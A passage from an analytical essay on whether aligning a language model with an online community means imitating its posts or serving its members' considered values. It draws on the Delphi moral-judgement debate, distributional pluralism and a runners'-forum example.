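On the fidelity view, aligning a model with a group means making it match that group. Chu and colleagues want a fine-tuned model to capture a community's "collective mindset", and they call comparing its text with members' own text "unbiased", in contrast to surveys. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide what the community's real values are. Lin and Wei, who measure alignment with votes, argue that a single standard for everyone marginalises minority norms, while a separate model for each person is expensive and has too little data to learn from. A defender could add that outsiders have often imposed what they saw as improvements on communities that didn't ask for them. Members who want a bot that talks like their forum may reasonably be annoyed to get a polite one that doesn't.

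On the evidence view, developers should use a community's posts because they are a good record of how members talk, what they know and what they consider normal. Lin and Wei found that models predicted a community's preferences best from its raw conversations, less well from a summary, and worst from a basic description. But developers don't have permission to enforce a community's norms just because the posts record them. Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as consent. They ask developers to be open about how they use a community's data, offer a way to opt out where feasible, and continue monitoring. For sensitive communities such as mental health forums, they want consultation before deployment. The evidence view also needs a fair way to choose a standard for judging a community's norms, since the posts can't supply one.

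Sceptics begin by pointing out a missing premise. Suppose a developer argues that the assistant should recommend taping the leg for sore shins because most people who reply to such questions recommend it. The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise, such as "the assistant should recommend what most people recommend". That premise is about what the assistant ought to do, and no number of posts can establish it. Supporters of the fidelity view can defend it by saying that communities have a right to govern themselves, but this is an argument about values, which measuring resemblance was supposed to avoid.

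The same reasoning applies to endorsed values. The conclusion the runners would reach after an evening's discussion is also a fact about them, and serving it requires a premise, roughly that people's considered judgements should count in how an assistant treats them. That premise seems much easier to defend than one that supports copying whatever they typed, because the runners themselves might object to the copying.

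### The Delphi dispute

Researchers have already had much of this argument about another model, Delphi. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, which takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral judgement. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing one to please a child.

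The researchers trained Delphi on about 1.7 million examples, most of them from a dataset called Social Chemistry. For that dataset, crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, read situations from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums. One of the forums was "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about the situations, such as that running a blender at 5 a.m. is rude. The researchers used software to turn the dataset's 292,000 rules into about 1.45 million examples, for instance by rewording them as questions or by reversing a judgement and labelling the result as false. The number of separate human judgements is therefore much smaller than 1.7 million.

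By majority vote among three crowdworkers, Delphi's answers were plausible 92.8% of the time. In an automatic test of its free-form answers, Delphi was right 93.5% of the time when neutral judgements counted as approval, but 80.4% when they were a separate category.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute first billed it as a "moral machine", and visitors could fairly easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers. The institute added a disclaimer within days and soon afterwards required users to accept three conditions before asking anything.

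Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, which states what people believe about right and wrong without claiming that they are correct. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) rejected that label within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argued that a moral judgement is about how things ought to be, so a system that produces such judgements prescribes behaviour whatever its makers intend. They also objected to treating the average judgement as the correct one. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close, but that weight could be checked. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce those prejudices.

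In the peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extended the criticism from Delphi to any model built for the same task. Societies change their morals through dissent, as they did over slavery, and people can't argue with a model that presents the views of a past majority as common sense. The authors call this "populism without democracy". It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for Delphi's answers, since they belong to no particular person or organisation. But Talat and colleagues accept that a collection of judgements might help describe a population's views, if researchers justified the method by comparing it with surveys, ethnographies and behavioural experiments.

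#### Is Delphi like an opinion survey?

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answered that reporting moral opinions doesn't mean endorsing them. The World Values Survey has published people's moral views since 1981, and nobody accuses its staff of telling respondents what to think. The researchers don't recommend Delphi as a source of advice and strongly oppose using it as a moral authority.

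This comparison would work better if Delphi's answers read like survey results. Jiang and colleagues call "people think abandoning babies is bad" descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" prescriptive, and Delphi's answers leave out "people think". But Talat and colleagues go too far when they write that providing ethical judgements is normative regardless of context. If Delphi instead answered "about 80% of our American crowdworkers would call this rude", it would convey similar information and prescribe very little.

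Jiang and colleagues also suggest that someone who believes in objective moral truth could treat averaging judgements like averaging guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. They don't commit themselves to this. Suppose there is a true answer, and that each person's judgement equals the truth plus a bias b that everyone shares plus a personal error e. The average of n judgements is then

average = truth + b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

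If the personal errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, asking more people shrinks the last term towards zero. It doesn't change b, so a larger crowd can't remove a prejudice that most of its members share.

Jiang and colleagues have the better argument about disagreement. Talat and colleagues objected that conflicting judgements are normal in a description but can't sensibly form the basis of a moral system, so praising the data's diversity amounts to wanting a model that contradicts itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers usually begin with conflicting intuitions. In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, philosophers revise particular judgements and general principles until the two fit together. However, that method rejects some judgements for reasons, while Delphi learns which judgements are common. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi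 doesn't resolve conflicts the way reflective equilibrium requires.

#### The 2025 version

In the journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are more careful about whose morals Delphi has learned. They describe it as trained to predict "the moral judgements of US participants", most of them educated and white. They still defend learning from many people's examples as a way to minimise the researchers' own value commitments, though they admit that complete neutrality may be impossible.

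To test Delphi for bias, researchers combined 213 social groups with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and the researchers counted every disagreement as bias. In a purely descriptive test, they would have asked whether the crowdworkers agreed with the statements. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%, so Delphi's answers apparently mix views about how the world is with views about how it should be.

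The researchers also built a hybrid system that checks Delphi's predictions against one another and against ten fixed moral principles. They wanted to prevent mistakes like approving of genocide "if it creates jobs". The principles come from a moral theory rather than the crowdworkers, so this later work is closer to the evidence view than the fidelity view.

### How far does the parallel with a forum go?

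Talat and colleagues observe that a model like Delphi can at best reproduce the mix of judgements that a poll of the same population would have found at the time. A model fine-tuned to imitate a forum can likewise at best reproduce the mix of posts, because fine-tuning minimises the same kind of error. In both cases the output usually doesn't include its source, so the runner who reads "tape it" doesn't learn who thinks so or how many people disagree.

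The forum imitator is harder to defend than Delphi because of what its sources were doing when they wrote. Delphi's crowdworkers were writing about right and wrong, so their answers are at least evidence of what they approve of. The runners were passing the time, and some were joking. If judgements people gave on request can't establish what a model ought to say, the runners' posts can hardly establish it.

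Other differences from Delphi favour the forum imitator. Delphi gave strangers verdicts on conduct in general, whereas a forum imitator need only be presented as showing how members talk. Members may recognise the voice and know when to discount it. If the moderators can correct the bot or switch it off, someone can also answer for what it writes. Talat and colleagues found that Delphi lacked this accountability. But the developer has to give moderators that control, and making the bot resemble the posts does not ensure that they get it.

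A forum's posts also contain more than moral judgements, including race dates, slang and opinions about shoes. The gap between "is" and "ought" is no reason to avoid copying the members' slang, such as their word for a bad blister.

### Matching a spread of answers

Delphi's developers say that it gathers the statistically dominant answers to moral questions, so minority views can disappear. Under distributional pluralism, an alternative that Sorensen and colleagues set out in 2024, a model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 60% of people would say yes and 40% no, the model answers yes about 60% of the time.

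This seems to support the fidelity view, since imitation also aims to match a distribution. On the runners' forum, 70% of replies about sore shins recommend tape, 25% are jokes and 5% say to stop running. One clear advantage of matching these proportions, rather than always giving the most common reply, is that about 50 of 1,000 runners who each asked once would be told to stop, instead of none.

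But the other 950 wouldn't. Each runner sees one reply, so only someone who collects all the replies would see the diversity. Telling every runner how members are split would respect their disagreement better than choosing a reply at random.

A developer also has to decide whether to match the spread of views across posts or across members. In the earlier example of a 1,000-member forum, 71% of posts but only 30% of members favoured training through pain, and no single model can match both figures. Distributional pluralism concerns how a model's answers are distributed, and a developer could apply it to members' considered views as easily as to their posts. It therefore supports imitation only where the spread of posts is what matters, as in some research.

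Measuring the match is also difficult. Lin and Wei tested how well models could predict the way a community's preferences divide among several comments. DeepSeek-R1's predictions were the closest on average, but its ranking of the comments had almost no correlation with the community's (0.009, where 1 is perfect agreement). A model that gave every comment a roughly equal share could produce this pattern, because its predictions would never be very far off.

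Lin and Wei also chose comments that differed in popularity and sentiment, so the mix in the test isn't what a visitor to the subreddit would see. Models did worse on subreddits with fewer subscribers. Claims to have matched a community's preferences therefore deserve the most suspicion when the community is small, and small communities are also the ones a universal standard is most likely to overlook.

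### The argument from platform mimicry

Models such as GPT-4chan, which learned to write like an abusive message board, have led some people to conclude that imitation is simply the wrong target. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Training on a platform's posts makes a model resemble the platform's discourse, and better training makes the resemblance closer.
2. A platform's discourse departs from what its members would endorse on reflection.
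3. The more closely a model reproduces discourse that members would disown, the worse it serves them.
4. A target is a bad one for alignment if getting closer to it serves the community worse.
5. Therefore, imitating discourse is a bad target for alignment with a community.

The claim about training has good support, at least for a community's general manner. Models are less reliable at matching how members react on a particular occasion.

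The second premise, that discourse departs from endorsed values, is true of some communities, but one extreme board can't establish it for all of them. It's unclear whether GPT-4chan supports the premise even for its own board. It does if the users would disown much of what they posted as bait, because the model then misrepresented them. But if they would stand by those posts, the model may have been well aligned with its community and harmful to everybody else. In both cases, resembling the community wasn't enough to make the model fit to talk to the public.

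The gap probably varies a great deal between forums. On a history forum whose moderators delete answers without sources, members would probably stand by most of what remains, because the rule exists to produce answers they can trust. On a board where people compete to shock each other, they might stand by much less. Gerard and Volkova's results hint at this variation, since typical replies were a much better guide to members' votes in r/askhistorians than in r/asksocialscience, but votes are not the same as endorsed values. None of the studies discussed so far measured both a community's posts and its members' considered views, so nobody can yet rank forums by the size of the gap. It also varies within a forum, since the runners would probably stand by their posts about shoelaces.

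The third premise is safe if it concerns only posts that members would disown, but a real corpus also contains good posts, and closer imitation reproduces more of both. Suppose that of every 100 replies, a clumsy imitator gives 63 good ones, 7 harmful ones and 30 that make no sense, while a better imitator gives 90 good ones and 10 harmful ones. The better imitator adds 27 good replies and 3 harmful ones. Members are worse off only if a harmful reply does more than nine times as much harm as a good reply does good, which is unlikely for advice about shoes but quite possible for advice about fasting.

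The fourth premise doesn't compare imitation with the alternatives. Asking members what they value and estimating what they would endorse also produce errors, and a developer who tries to serve members' endorsed values but gets them badly wrong could do more harm than one who imitates their discourse well. The premise also assumes that the model exists to serve members, which isn't true of a model built for research.

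A model's resemblance to a community's posts doesn't by itself show that the model serves the community. Resemblance is also a poor sole target where the posts are likely to differ from what members would endorse and mistakes have serious consequences. This is enough reason to reject the fidelity view as a general account of alignment, but not to stop training on posts.

### Which target fits which use?

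Much of the disagreement becomes easier to settle once the model has a definite job.

| Use | What the model should match | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research on a community | The posts, including how varied they are | The researcher needs to see what members say, even if they would regret it |
| Moderation tools | The posts for recognising content, and agreed rules within outside limits for deciding what to remove | Common content can break the rules, and unusual content can be valuable |
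| Style matching | The posts for tone and vocabulary, with the content from another source | Members may want a familiar voice without the usual mistakes |
| Advice to members | Endorsed values, within outside limits | Someone may act on the answer |

Chu and colleagues describe models of communities as digital twins on which researchers can try out questions and tests. Fidelity to the community's discourse is the right target for this research, but only when the questions are about discourse. A researcher who wants to know what members believe should check the model against surveys or interviews, as Talat and colleagues call for in descriptive ethics.

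Moderators can use an imitator to recognise coded language that an outsider would miss. In a related example, Delphi was trained further on only 100 examples from each of two hate speech collections, and it then detected hate speech about 4% and 6% better than the best alternative tested. What it had learned from crowdworkers helped it recognise hate speech, but the collections' labels determined what counted as hate speech. A forum's tool likewise needs a separate standard for what may stay. If it used typical posts as that standard, it might flag the one reply warning the runner about a stress fracture.

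Developers who want only the forum's style could have an imitator write several drafts and a second system choose among them. Jiang and colleagues did something similar with stories, using one model to propose sentences and Delphi to pick the most morally positive ones. Human raters found the resulting stories 12% to 31% more prosocial than those from the strongest alternatives, and just as well written.

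Choosing among drafts works only if one of them is good. If 5% of an imitator's replies tell the runner to stop, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 independent drafts will. A safer approach would be to settle the content first and then put it in the forum's voice, as in "Twelve days feels like ages, but one sore spot on the bone could be a fracture. Get it scanned before you tape anything." The developer still has to exclude parts of the style that would be false coming from a bot, such as "I ran on mine for a month".

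Copying the posts is hardest to justify when a member asks for advice, because that member wants to know what to do. The posts still show which mistakes the assistant should expect. It can tell the runner that other members will probably suggest tape, and explain why that is a bad idea for pain at a single point on the bone. On a well-moderated forum, an imitator might give good advice most of the time, but the developer would learn this by checking its answers against what members and experts accept, not by measuring how closely they resemble the posts. Nobody can check every answer, so it makes sense to start with questions where a wrong answer could cause lasting harm.
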